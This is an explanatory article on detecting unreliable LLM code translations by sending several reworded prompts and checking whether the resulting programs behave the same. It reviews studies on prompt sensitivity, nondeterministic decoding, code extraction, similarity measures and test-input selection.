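# Using several prompts and checking agreement to catch unreliable code translations

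## What is a multi-prompt agreement check?

Code translation is the rewriting of a program in another programming language so that it behaves the same. Companies use it to move old software to newer languages and platforms, and large language models can now do it in bulk. A model may translate the original program, called the source program, differently when the instruction is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. In a multi-prompt agreement check, a developer sends the source program to the model with several differently worded instructions, compares the translations, and treats a difference between them as a warning that they may be unreliable.

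### How a translation can look right and be wrong

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) counts a translation as successful if it compiles, runs without an error and passes the existing tests. In the study, seven models translated 1,700 pieces of code between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Of the translations that failed, 77.8% did not compile, 8.4% crashed while running, and 13.4% ran to the end and gave a wrong result. These proportions come from 2023 models and are now out of date. The kind of failure still matters, because a compiler reports a syntax error at once, whereas a wrong result stays hidden until somebody runs the program on an input that exposes it.

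Division is a simple case. Python's `//` operator divides and rounds down, so `-22 // 10` gives −3, an example from Python's official FAQ that Reedy (2017) quotes. Java's `/` rounds whole-number division toward zero, according to the language specification text in Microsoft's *Division Operator /*, so `-22 / 10` gives −2. Pan and colleagues found that a model translated `i // 10` as `i / 10`. The Java line compiles, looks like the original, and gives the same result for every positive number. They also found a 64-bit Python `float` translated as a 32-bit Java `Float`, which failed only on a very large number.

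Models learn statistical correspondences between languages from large collections of code. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) argues that this works for common patterns but often fails where a correct translation depends on what the program does when it runs. This can happen, for example, when two languages use the same symbol to mean different things.

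Much stronger models still fall into it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude, Anthropic's model, to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to the language Rust. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.) The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Bun's entire test suite, with over a million assertions, passed before Sumner merged the new code, yet the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig program called a function inside an `assert`, whose contents Zig runs in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which release builds omit along with its contents, so the function ran on developers' machines but not in the release version.

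### Unit tests and pass@1

A unit test calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For the division example, a test might require that 25 gives 2. Both the right and the wrong translation pass this test, and both also pass a test with −20, which divides evenly. Their outputs differ only for negative numbers that leave a remainder, and a programmer who never thought about negative numbers will not have written a test for that case. *Kaizen* (2026) reports the same difficulty in translated programs for high-performance computing, where the errors that the compiler doesn't catch depend on the input and the developers' fixed tests miss them.

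A translation that passes its tests may still be wrong, and how likely that is depends on the tests. Pan and colleagues found that translations failed more often when there were more tests per program, with a correlation between 0.64 and 0.85 depending on the model. Stricter testing may not explain all of this, since harder programs may also have more tests.

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the tests. (The looser pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k programs passes.) *TREAT* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) used pass@1 to score 26 models on translation between Python and Java. GPT-5 reached 97.9%, and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 49.6%. Even at 97.9%, about two translations in a hundred fail, and the score doesn't show which ones. The agreement check is meant to find them.

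### Why the same request gives different programs

A prompt is the text that a model receives, here an instruction together with the source program. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a procedure called the decoder picks one token, and the chosen token joins the text on which the next step depends. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the formula as

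pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. In their worked example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the leading token has a probability of 63.7%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that to 45.3%, and lowering it to 0.5 raises it to 86.9%.

A sampling decoder draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge at a single token and produce different programs. In repeated sampling, the user runs the same prompt several times to get answers that vary because of this randomness.

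At a temperature of exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead of sampling, which is known as greedy decoding. The wording of the prompt can still change the output because it affects the scores. Suppose that a plain request for a Java translation puts `/` slightly ahead of `Math.floorDiv`, Java's library method for division that rounds down, and that a request stressing identical behaviour reverses the order. At temperature 0 the model would answer the plain request with `/` on every run and the stricter request with `Math.floorDiv` on every run, so someone who tried only one of the prompts would see perfect consistency.

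Even temperature 0 does not remove all run-to-run variation. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, fast serving software chooses that order according to the shape of the computation, which changes when a server handles several requests together. If two tokens are almost tied, the last digits determine which one is chosen. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to fluctuating server load, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes.

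The remaining variation is larger than one might expect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the software routine for attention, a core computation in these models, and saw different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different text can still give the same result, and Verma measures the two separately. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that raising numerical precision to 32 bits brought the variation in accuracy close to zero across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

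When two prompt variants give different programs, the wording may not be the reason. To find out, an experimenter has to run each prompt more than once and see how much the answers vary when the wording stays fixed. In 2025, Barrie and colleagues built a stability score on this comparison, for labelling texts rather than for code. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes how the score measures consistency both within one prompt and across similar prompts. The cause of the variation matters less to a developer who only wants a warning, since a translation that changes by chance is also suspect. It matters more when deciding whether rewording the prompt adds anything to repeating it unchanged.

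### Evaluation, ensemble and check

*SoK*, a December 2025 survey of security in AI for code by Wu, Li and colleagues, lists "prompt ensembles with agreement checking or multi-prompt evaluation" among the defences for translation. The phrase groups together three practices that start from the same material but serve different purposes.

Suppose a Python function returns `i // 10`, and a model translates it into Java under three prompts. The bare prompt asks only for a translation. The strict prompt asks for identical behaviour on every input. The role prompt begins by telling the model that it is an experienced Java developer. The bare and role prompts might both produce `i / 10`, while the strict prompt produces `Math.floorDiv(i, 10)`.

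Multi-prompt evaluation measures a model by running it on many tasks that have tests, with several prompts for each task. This function could be one of those tasks. If its tests include −22, the translation from the strict prompt passes and those from the bare and role prompts fail. Averaging the results over all the tasks and prompts gives a score that depends less on one lucky or unlucky wording. Gao and colleagues take an instruction from an earlier benchmark, have GPT-4o write two paraphrases of it, and check the paraphrases by hand. The score can help a company choose a model, but it doesn't show whether a new translation is correct when nobody has written tests for it.

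A prompt ensemble is meant to produce an answer. The developer collects the three Java programs and applies a rule, such as a majority vote, to turn them into one. Here `i / 10` wins two to one, so the ensemble returns a faulty program. Another rule might have picked better, but an ensemble of this kind always returns a program.

A developer uses an agreement check to decide whether to trust one particular answer. Suppose the developer plans to use the program from the bare prompt and runs all three programs on the inputs 25, 40 and −22. The bare and role prompts' programs return 2, 4 and −2, while the strict prompt's program returns 2, 4 and −3. The outputs differ on −22, so the developer flags the translation for review. The comparison does not show which program is right, and it would have missed the difference if the developer had tested only positive numbers. The check tests for behavioural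 agreement, which means that programs give the same outputs on the same test inputs, however much their text differs.

Given the same three programs, a majority vote therefore picks a faulty translation, while an agreement check gives a useful warning. A developer can also combine the two by accepting the vote's winner only when the vote is unanimous or nearly so.

Translation has one advantage over writing code from a description, because the source program already defines the right output. If a developer can run that program on −22 and see that it returns −3, the result is more direct evidence than any comparison among translations. The agreement check is most useful when the old program is hard to run, or as a low-effort way to find inputs that deserve a closer look.

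### Unstable and incorrect translations

A translation is unstable if its behaviour changes with the wording of the prompt, and incorrect if it behaves differently from the source program. A translation can have either one of these problems, both or neither.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | No flag. The developer accepts a good translation. | No flag. The error gets through. |
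| **Unstable** | Flag. The developer reviews a good translation for nothing. | Flag. The developer has a chance to catch the error. |

The division example falls in the bottom right cell if the developer was going to use the program from the bare prompt, and in the bottom left cell if they were going to use the one from the strict prompt. If all three prompts had produced `i / 10`, the example would be in the top right cell. It would then be a shared error, which is a mistake that appears under most or all prompt variants, so checking for agreement doesn't reveal it.

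If the source program has one definite output for an input and two translations give different outputs for it, at least one translation is wrong, though it may not be the one the developer meant to use. Agreement does not prove that the translations are right, because several programs can be wrong in the same way.

The check detects only instability, so its value depends on how often unstable translations are also incorrect. For example, a check might flag 25 of 100 translations when 20 of the 100 are incorrect. If instability were unrelated to error, about 5 of the flagged translations would be incorrect, about as many as in a random 25. If 15 of the flagged translations are incorrect, the developer can find three quarters of the incorrect translations by reviewing a quarter of the batch, though 5 would remain among the 75 unflagged translations.

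Evidence from code generation, where a model writes a program from a description, suggests that stability and correctness don't always go together. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, rewrote programming tasks in different emotional tones and personal styles and gave them to 14 models. All four combinations of high or low accuracy with high or low stability appeared. The rank correlation between performance and stability was −0.43, which is hard to distinguish statistically from zero with only 14 models. These results compare whole models, however, while the check depends on how stability relates to correctness from one translation to the next within a single model. A model with a good average can still be unstable on exactly the tasks it gets wrong.

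## How much does rewording the prompt change the code?

An agreement check can flag a translation only if rewording the prompt sometimes changes the program, and how often that happens depends on the task. Gao and colleagues tested 26 models on seven kinds of programming tasks, using three wordings of each request. The wording mattered most in reviewing code, writing tests and spotting security flaws. Claude-3.5-Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, ranked as high as 3rd and as low as 18th depending on the prompt. In translation between Python and Java, the great majority of models kept the same rank under all three prompts, and none moved by more than five places.

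Rank is a rough measure of prompt sensitivity because it depends on how close together the models' scores are. In code review, all 26 average scores lie between 26.9% and 31.7%, so a one-point change can move a model past many others. Translation scores range from 49.6% to 97.9%, so ranks are steadier even if scores change just as much. But thirteen models scored between 80% and 88% in translation, and a gain of less than two points would have moved Claude Sonnet 4 past four of them. Since most models still kept their ranks, their translation scores probably changed little, unless a wording raised or lowered all of them together.

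Code translation is plausibly less sensitive to rewording than code generation, because the source program determines the correct output however the prompt is worded. In code generation, any rewording of the prompt also rewords the specification. Most measurements of prompt sensitivity come from code generation, so they may overstate how much a translation would change.

### How far the text of the program drifts

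In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) gradually altered code-generation prompts and measured how much the resulting programs differed from those generated with the original wording. They added keyboard typos, swapped words for synonyms, or had a model paraphrase the text. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 0 and sent every request five times. Their similarity score compares two programs' syntax trees, the nested structures of statements and expressions that a compiler builds from the code. The score ranges from 0 for completely different programs to 1 for identical ones.

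Typos changed the code the most. Similarity fell to about 0.3 when 60% of the characters were affected, but by then the prompt was nearly unreadable. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered similarity sharply, and further replacements lowered it slowly. It ended just under 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini and never went below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Light paraphrasing also caused a clear drop, and heavy paraphrasing made little further difference. Modest rewording may therefore produce most of the variation available for an agreement check.

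Some of the drift has nothing to do with the wording. When Paleyes and colleagues repeated an unaltered prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reached a similarity of only about 0.9, and the other two models varied more. The kind of task made a large difference too:

- On 20 long-published exercises from the website LeetCode, the programs drifted least. The models had probably seen these exercises in training and could recognise them from a damaged prompt.
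- On 20 LeetCode exercises from March 2025, similarity fell below 0.5 only after changes to more than half of the prompt.
- On 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, similarity was 0.7 even between repeats of the same prompt, and changing 10% of the prompt took it below 0.5.

Like the last group, a company's private code is new to the model. But an open-ended request for a game or a simulation, unlike a translation, has many acceptable answers.

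Structural similarity is also a poor measure of correctness. Replacing `i / 10` with `Math.floorDiv(i, 10)` barely changes the syntax tree but can change the result when `i` is negative, and two programs with very different trees can behave identically. Paleyes and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked.

### How much test scores move

Most studies that run the programs use HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI. Each prompt gives the first line of a function, a brief description and usually a few examples. The generated function counts as correct if it passes the task's tests.

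In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made 12,834 variants of these prompts using ten kinds of change. They had five open models of about 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) generate ten programs for each variant. When GPT-4o paraphrased the description, pass@1 fell from 68.0% to 60.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 57.6% to 54.1% for Llama 3.1. Typos in the function's name lowered both models' scores by less than a point. *MutEval* is a testing tool presented in March 2026. When its developers reworded HumanEval prompts for four models, pass@1 fell by 8–18%.

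Ma and colleagues also started from HumanEval, but varied the emotion and style of the prompts. A prompt might sound frustrated, calm or excited, or read as if a cautious engineer or a theorist had written it. They made 30 variants of each task at each of three strengths, from light changes in vocabulary to a thorough change of style, and kept the function's signature fixed. The average pass rate moved by 7.8 percentage points for light rewording, 8.2 for moderate and 7.8 for heavy. As with the paraphrases in *Code Roulette*, heavier rewording made little difference.

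Ma and colleagues turn such changes into a stability score. For a task with original prompt p and variants v at strength d, they compute

E(p, d) = 1 − average over v of |s(p) − s(v)|

where s is the share of 16 generated programs that pass, weighted by the probability the model gave to each program. They average E over all tasks for each strength and combine the three averages:

AUC-E = (E(0.1) + 4·E(0.2) + E(0.3)) / 9

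A perfectly stable model has E = 1 throughout, so the highest possible score under this formula is 6/9, or 0.667. The small model Qwen-1.5B scored 0.646, close to the maximum. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest pass@1 of the 14 models, 82%, but the lowest stability, about 0.40.

This contrast fits the weak link between performance and stability across the 14 models, but some of it may come from how stability is scored. A model that fails a task under every wording is counted as fully stable on that task, and the weakest of the 14 passed only 2.9% of the time. An agreement check on a model like that could raise few warnings even though most of its programs were wrong.

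The results so far are all for Python. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extended ReCode, a Python benchmark of altered prompts, to Java, C++ and JavaScript. It tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 29 kinds of change. Seventeen of these affect the description or the function's name, through typos, synonyms, changes of tense or translation into another human language and back. The other twelve alter a partly written program that the model has to complete. The changes hurt performance most in C++ and least in Java, and larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

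Rabbi and colleagues' strictest score counts a task as solved only if the programs for all five variants of a prompt pass. By this measure, results fell by as much as 90%, for the smallest model writing Java from altered descriptions. This score exaggerates the effect on any single prompt. If each variant gave a correct program 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be correct only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. When they required only three of the five variants to pass, the result typically changed for 5% to 20% of tasks.

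The same arithmetic applies to an agreement check that requires all translations to agree. Each added prompt is another chance for a translation to differ, so the check flags more programs, including some only because an added translation contains an error.

### Rewording a request or changing it

Prompt variants should be different wordings of the same request. If a change deletes a requirement, the request is different, and two programs that disagree may both be reasonable answers. One HumanEval task is to write a function that inserts a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. A shortened variant reduces the description to inserting the number into the list. A program that puts the number at the end would satisfy that description, though not the example that follows it. If the two prompts lead to programs that disagree, the reason may be that the second prompt is unclear,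 so the disagreement is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

The example comes from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), which measured the two kinds of change separately. To find out whether short benchmark descriptions exaggerate prompt sensitivity, the paper also compared HumanEval, whose descriptions average 231 characters, with 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A LiveCodeBench prompt contains a full description, limits on the input values, the input and output format, and several worked examples, so much of the information appears more than once.

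Ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, solved the original and altered versions at temperature 0. Akli and colleagues report these average changes in pass@1, in percentage points:

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

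When Akli and colleagues changed short task descriptions, removing a requirement did far more harm than adding noise. On the long LiveCodeBench descriptions, no change altered the average score by more than a point, presumably because the model could recover the missing information from the rest of the prompt. The drops in average score that other researchers found on HumanEval are therefore probably larger than they would be on fully specified tasks. A translation prompt that includes the complete source program is closer to the LiveCodeBench descriptions, although the study tested only code generation.

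The variants in the middle row of the table mix rewording with loss of information. Replacing "sort" with "arrange" is close to a plain rewording but less precise, and many of these variants also gave the function a less informative name. For HumanEval, Akli and colleagues also tested the vaguer description with the original function name. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 96.3%, slightly above its 95.7% on the original prompts, and fell to 89.0% only when the name changed as well. GPT-5-mini lost 5.4 points from the description alone. Both models lost 9.7 points when the prompt omitted a requirement, about as much as some much smaller models. Stronger models have since replaced both 2025 models, but greater capability gave little protection in this comparison.

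Other studies are less careful to separate rewording a prompt from changing its meaning. Wang and colleagues introduce the effect of wording with a task on which a model wrote 3 correct programs out of 10, then 6 out of 10 after they added the sentence "Avoid the empty string." They say this change preserves the meaning, but the added sentence states a requirement that the original description conveyed only through an example. Another of their ten kinds of change removes all the examples, which lowered the DeepSeek model's pass@1 from 68.0% to 56.3%, the largest drop for that model.

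The bare and strict translation prompts in the `i // 10` example are also slightly different requests, because the bare one only implies that behaviour must be identical. If the two translations differ, the model may have used ordinary Java division because the bare prompt seemed to allow it. Flagging the difference is still useful, since the developer needs identical behaviour in either case, but the difference shouldn't count as evidence that harmless rewording makes the model unreliable.

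### Why a stable score can hide unstable answers

Suppose a model translates 100 functions under each of two prompts, and 80 translations pass their tests each time. The same 80 functions may pass under both prompts, or 70 may pass under both, 10 only under the first, 10 only under the second, and 10 under neither. In the second case, rewording the prompt changes whether 20 of the translations pass, even though the score stays at 80%.

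If a developer compares the two translations of each function on the test inputs, they will differ for all 20. Suppose the developer planned to use the first prompt's translations. Of these, 20 are faulty, and the comparison flags 10. The other 10 fail under both prompts and may be shared errors.

If two prompts each score 80% on the same 100 functions, between 0 and 40 functions could flip, meaning that one prompt's translation is correct and the other's is wrong. This range narrows as models improve. GPT-5 averaged 97.9% in Gao and colleagues' translation tasks, and if two prompts each score that high, at most about 4 translations in 100 can flip.

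In code generation, rewording a prompt commonly flips results between right and wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini solved 52.5% of the problems with both the original prompts and the vaguer ones, but 62 problems went from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong, together about 12% of the set. (Akli and colleagues' table of flips labels this model GPT-4o-mini, but the counts match GPT-5-mini's scores.) For Claude Sonnet 4, 52 problems went from wrong to right and 64 from right to wrong, while its score fell by only 1.2 points.

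On HumanEval, the vaguer prompts changed the result on only about 8% of the tasks for these two models, but nearly all the changes were from pass to fail, so the average score fell by about 7 points. The longer LiveCodeBench descriptions thus kept the average score steady without making individual answers any steadier. The difference is partly due to task difficulty. Both models solve about 96% of HumanEval with the original prompts, which leaves few failures that a new wording could fix.

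Akli and colleagues examined cases by hand and concluded that particular words, names or numbers can lead a model towards a memorised solution that doesn't fit the problem, which would explain why a vaguer prompt can help. In one problem about the shortest route through all the cities on a road network, the model used a correct general method when the prompt left out the maximum road length, but used a shortcut that works only for some networks when the prompt included it. This explanation is an interpretation of the outputs, since nobody observed the model's reasoning. If it is right, adding detail will not reliably produce one best prompt, and different wordings may each avoid some errors that the others cause.

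Akli and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so chance may account for some of the flips even at temperature 0. Chance plays a larger part in the results of Wang and colleagues, who generated ten programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.8. When they replaced words in the descriptions with synonyms, Llama 3.1's pass@1 stayed at 57.56%, but the share of correct programs for an individual variant differed from that for the original prompt by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

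Random sampling alone can produce differences of this size. If a model solves a task half the time, the success rates of two batches of ten programs from the same prompt will differ by about 18 points on average. The gap is smaller for tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. For Llama 3.1, the smallest average difference was 8.7 points, for synonyms in variable names. This noise is roughly the same for all ten kinds of change, so it can hardly exceed that figure. Paraphrased descriptions gave an average difference of 14.9 points, so they seem to have had a real effect on individual tasks. The effect of the synonyms is harder to tell from chance.

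### Comparisons of translation prompts

Few researchers have compared prompts for code translation, and those who did mostly changed more than the wording. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (Aljagthami, Banabila and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 on translation between C++, Java, Python and C#. The concise prompt was a one-sentence request for a translation. The detailed prompt listed ten requirements, such as keeping the logic, variable names and comments, and producing identical outputs for identical inputs. The detailed prompt scored higher for all models and translation directions, and English prompts scored 13–15% higher than Arabic ones.

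These results are weak evidence about correctness. The sample had only 24 functions, and Aljagthami and colleagues did not run the translations. They scored them with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference version, and CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax and data flow. Asking the model to keep variable names and structure is likely to raise the overlap with the reference whether or not the program works better. In their table, a Java program copied unchanged and labelled as C# gets a BLEU score of 77.15, almost as high as the 77.60 for GPT-4o's actual translations from Java to C#.

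Tai, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *NL in the Middle*, did run the translations. They used 1,000 programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Python, translated each into the other four languages, and counted a translation as successful if it compiled, ran and passed the tests. Some prompts had the model explain the program in plain language, or set out its syntax tree, as part of its reasoning before it translated. Other prompts split the work in two, so that the model first turned the program into a summary or a tree and then wrote the translation from that alone. The open model Open Gpt4 8X7B gave these results:

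| Prompt | Successful translations |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 28.6% |
| Direct request with one example translation | 33.5% |
| Example, with reasoning through a syntax tree | 32.2% |
| Example, with reasoning in plain language | 42.4% |
| Two steps, by way of a plain-language summary | 10.7% |
| Two steps, by way of a syntax tree | 2.6% |

The spread is far wider than paraphrasing produced, but these prompts also change the procedure. In the two-step version with a summary, the model no longer sees the source program when it writes the translation. A summary with the phrase "divide by ten" omits the rule for rounding negative numbers. The syntax tree should keep nearly all of that information, but it did even worse, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The model may be bad at writing or reading syntax trees.

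On a second set of programs, plain-language reasoning raised the same model's success rate from 17.6% to 24.3%. But on the first set, it lowered the success rate of CodeGen, an older model trained for code, from 18.4% with the direct request to 4.9%.

Because of that fall, an agreement check built from these two prompts would raise a false alarm for at least 73% of CodeGen's correct translations from the direct request, since the other prompt's version would be faulty. A developer can avoid many of these false alarms by first testing each prompt on some programs that already have tests, using the same model that will do the translation.

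## How does the check decide whether two translations agree?

Suppose a developer wants to translate a Python function that returns `n // 2` into Java. An agreement check on this function has seven steps:

1. Write several prompt variants, for example five, that all ask for the same translation.
2. Send each prompt to the model with the source program, and keep one reply from each.
3. Extract the Java code from each reply.
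4. Compile the programs.
5. Run them on the same test inputs and compare the outputs.
6. Put programs that behave the same in one group.
7. Accept the translation if the programs agree enough, and otherwise flag it for review.

Most published versions of this procedure come from code generation and use repeated sampling instead of prompt variants. That changes only the first two steps, since the others work on any set of programs. Most problems arise in the middle steps, where careless extraction or comparison can make two good translations look different, and weak test inputs can make a bad translation look the same as a good one.

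### Getting a program out of the reply

A model's reply often contains more than code, such as an introductory sentence, a closing explanation, or the three back-ticks that mark the start and end of a code block. A compiler rejects all of these. Suppose two prompts produce the same Java function, but one reply ends with a sentence about rounding. If the developer compiles both replies unedited, that one fails, and the check reports a disagreement even though the translations are identical.

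*Exploring the Impact of the Output Format* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven open models on 3,820 translation pairs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python, and found that outputs often needed post-processing. The abstract gives the range as 26.4% to 73.7% of outputs. The detailed results, from samples the researchers sorted by hand, differ slightly. With the researchers' own prompt, 73.6% of outputs needed post-processing and 26.4% were usable unchanged. With a prompt from Pan and colleagues, 40.5% needed post-processing.

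The prompt also affected what kind of clean-up the replies needed. The researchers' own prompt asked for code only, yet 59.3% of the replies to it contained added text, usually around a code block. Pan and colleagues' prompt didn't ask for code only, but just 32.7% of the replies to it had added text. A developer who compared replies to these two prompts without first extracting the code would mostly detect differences in format.

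Macedo and colleagues then wrote a third prompt that asked for the program in a code block, and used a search pattern to copy out the contents of the first block. Averaged over the eleven models, the results were:

| What the researchers compiled | Compiled | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply to their own prompt | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Code extracted from the same replies | 35.7% | 21.0% |
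| Code extracted from replies to the code-block prompt | 52.2% | 31.9% |

With the code-block prompt, the share of programs from the model Mixtral 8x7B that compiled fell from 53.5% to zero, which the average does not show. The prompt ended with an opening row of back-ticks for the model to continue from, but Mixtral started a new block. The search pattern therefore copied the text between the two openings and missed the program. An agreement check that compared these two prompts would have flagged every Mixtral translation that worked under the first prompt.

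These models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the precautions still take little effort. A developer can put the same format instruction in every prompt variant and check a few extracted programs by eye. If a reply contains no code, the developer can repeat the request instead of counting it as a disagreement.

A program that still fails to compile after clean extraction is a faulty translation. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves such programs out. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) puts each one in its own group. A third option is to group together all programs with the same error.

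How the check treats translations that don't compile can reverse its result. Suppose two of five translations compile and behave the same, and the other three don't compile. If the developer leaves out the three failures, the remaining two programs agree perfectly. If each failure forms its own group, the largest group holds only two of the five. If the failures share a group, the largest group consists of broken programs. Leaving them out is the riskiest choice here, because the check would accept a translation even though the model failed under three of the five prompts. Requiring a minimum number of compiled programs avoids this.

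### Text, structure or behaviour

Similar text is a poor guide to whether two translations behave the same, although text is the simplest thing to compare. Sharma and David give an example from code generation, where the task is to count the passengers over 60 in a list of 15-character records whose 12th and 13th characters give the age. Three programs from GPT-3.5 use different loops and variable names, and all three are correct. Three programs from an older model, CodeGen, are the same line for line except that they read the age from different positions, all of them wrong. The three wrong programs have more similar text than the three correct ones, but only the correct ones behave the same.

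Each of the usual measures can fail in both directions, apart from exact text:

| Measure | Equivalent programs it may separate | Different programs it may merge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Programs that differ only in a variable name | None, if they run under the same conditions |
| BLEU and CodeBLEU | Programs that use different library calls for the same result | Long programs that differ in one operator |
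| Syntax trees | A loop and a function that calls itself | Programs that differ only in a number, if the comparison ignores numbers |
| Embeddings | Programs with different names and style | Programs with the same names but different logic |
| Behaviour on shared inputs | Programs that give different but equally valid answers | Programs that differ only on untested inputs |
| Formal equivalence | Programs too complex for the tool to analyse | Programs that differ only beyond the depth of the search |

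BLEU and CodeBLEU normally compare a translation with a reference version, but a developer could also use them to compare two translations. BLEU can count `Array.sort()` as one word although it has five parts, so Jiao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation*, insert spaces between the parts before they compute the score. Spacing doesn't help when two programs use different calls for the same purpose. In C++, `map.find(e) != map.end()` and `map.count(e) > 0` both test whether a map contains `e`, but they share little text. No cut-off score solves this, because replacing `/` with `Math.floorDiv` in a long function can change the result, yet it changes the score less than harmlessly renaming a variable throughout.

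Syntax trees leave out layout and comments, and a comparison can also ignore names. They are a poor guide to behaviour but can be useful as a second test. *CodeChemist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a method for generating code in languages with little training data, such as Lua. The method generates ten programs and accepts the majority's answer straight away only if all ten behave the same on the test inputs and their trees fall into no more than two groups. The tree condition guards against wrong programs that can give the same outputs by coincidence when the inputs are weak, but correct programs with three different designs also fail it.

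An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Some researchers instead use a model that predicts whether one sentence implies another. Both methods were developed for ordinary language. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that a model of the second kind grouped programs inconsistently, and suggests that the model may have relied on shared variable names or similar syntax.

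Checking for formal equivalence avoids the need to choose test inputs. Sharma and David use symbolic execution, in which a tool runs a program with a symbol in place of each input value and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. To compare `n / 2` with `Math.floorDiv(n, 2)`, such a tool would look for a value of `n` that gives different results, like −7 or any other negative odd number. But no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so Sharma and David search only to a fixed depth and could miss an error that first appears in a loop's thousandth iteration. All the programs in an agreement check are in the target language, so one tool for that language would be enough, whereas comparing a translation with its source program would require a tool that handles both languages.

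The same two researchers later preferred to run the programs, because symbolic execution takes a lot of computation. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) record what each program does on a shared list of inputs and group two programs together only if their whole records match.

### Choosing the test inputs

Most of these studies create inputs by fuzzing, which means randomly changing existing ones. A fuzzer might alter a number, shuffle a list or change the format of a string while keeping each value's type. The first inputs can come from existing tests. If there are none, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues suggest asking a language model for some or searching for them automatically (*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, 2026). They also warn that a model's programs may look better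 when tested on inputs from the same model. This is a plausible risk in translation too, since a model that overlooks negative numbers in the code may overlook them again when it writes the tests.

*Kaizen* reports a code translation error that the developers' tests missed. A model translated a simulation of nerve cells from CUDA, which runs on Nvidia's graphics chips, to OpenMP, which works on a wider range of hardware. The translation omitted the line that counts down the time during which a cell can't fire again, but its output still matched the original's on all three of the developers' test inputs, which simulated between 10,000 and 500,000 cells. The fuzzer found a difference with only 1,280 cells and a single time step, because the random starting values for that size exposed the error. *Kaizen* compares a translation with its source program, but an agreement check could have used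 the same input to distinguish this translation from a correct one.

Besides random changes, *Kaizen* tries extreme values, such as a one-element array, and favours inputs that reach parts of the translation that earlier inputs missed. This last technique relies on coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. He and colleagues report that their inputs covered 92–94% of the lines and 87–89% of the branches in the generated programs. High coverage is reassuring for programs with many branches, but it doesn't help with the division example. That function has one line and no branches, so a test with 7 covers all of it and still misses the error.

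It makes sense to choose test inputs that target known differences between the two languages. Examples are negative numbers when a program divides, very large numbers when the new language has a fixed integer size, and accented letters when the languages count characters differently. A developer can write these inputs by hand from a list of the differences and use the fuzzer to generate the rest.

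An input also has to be valid. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the program takes a list of numbers, replaces every digit of each number with that number's largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and adds up the results. All ten generated programs handle positive numbers correctly. When the fuzzer produced a negative number, eight treated the minus sign as another character, which would turn −523 into 5555, and the other two stopped with an error. The check therefore sorted the programs into two groups, even though the disagreement does not affect ordinary use. In a migration, records of the values the old program receives would help to rule out such inputs.

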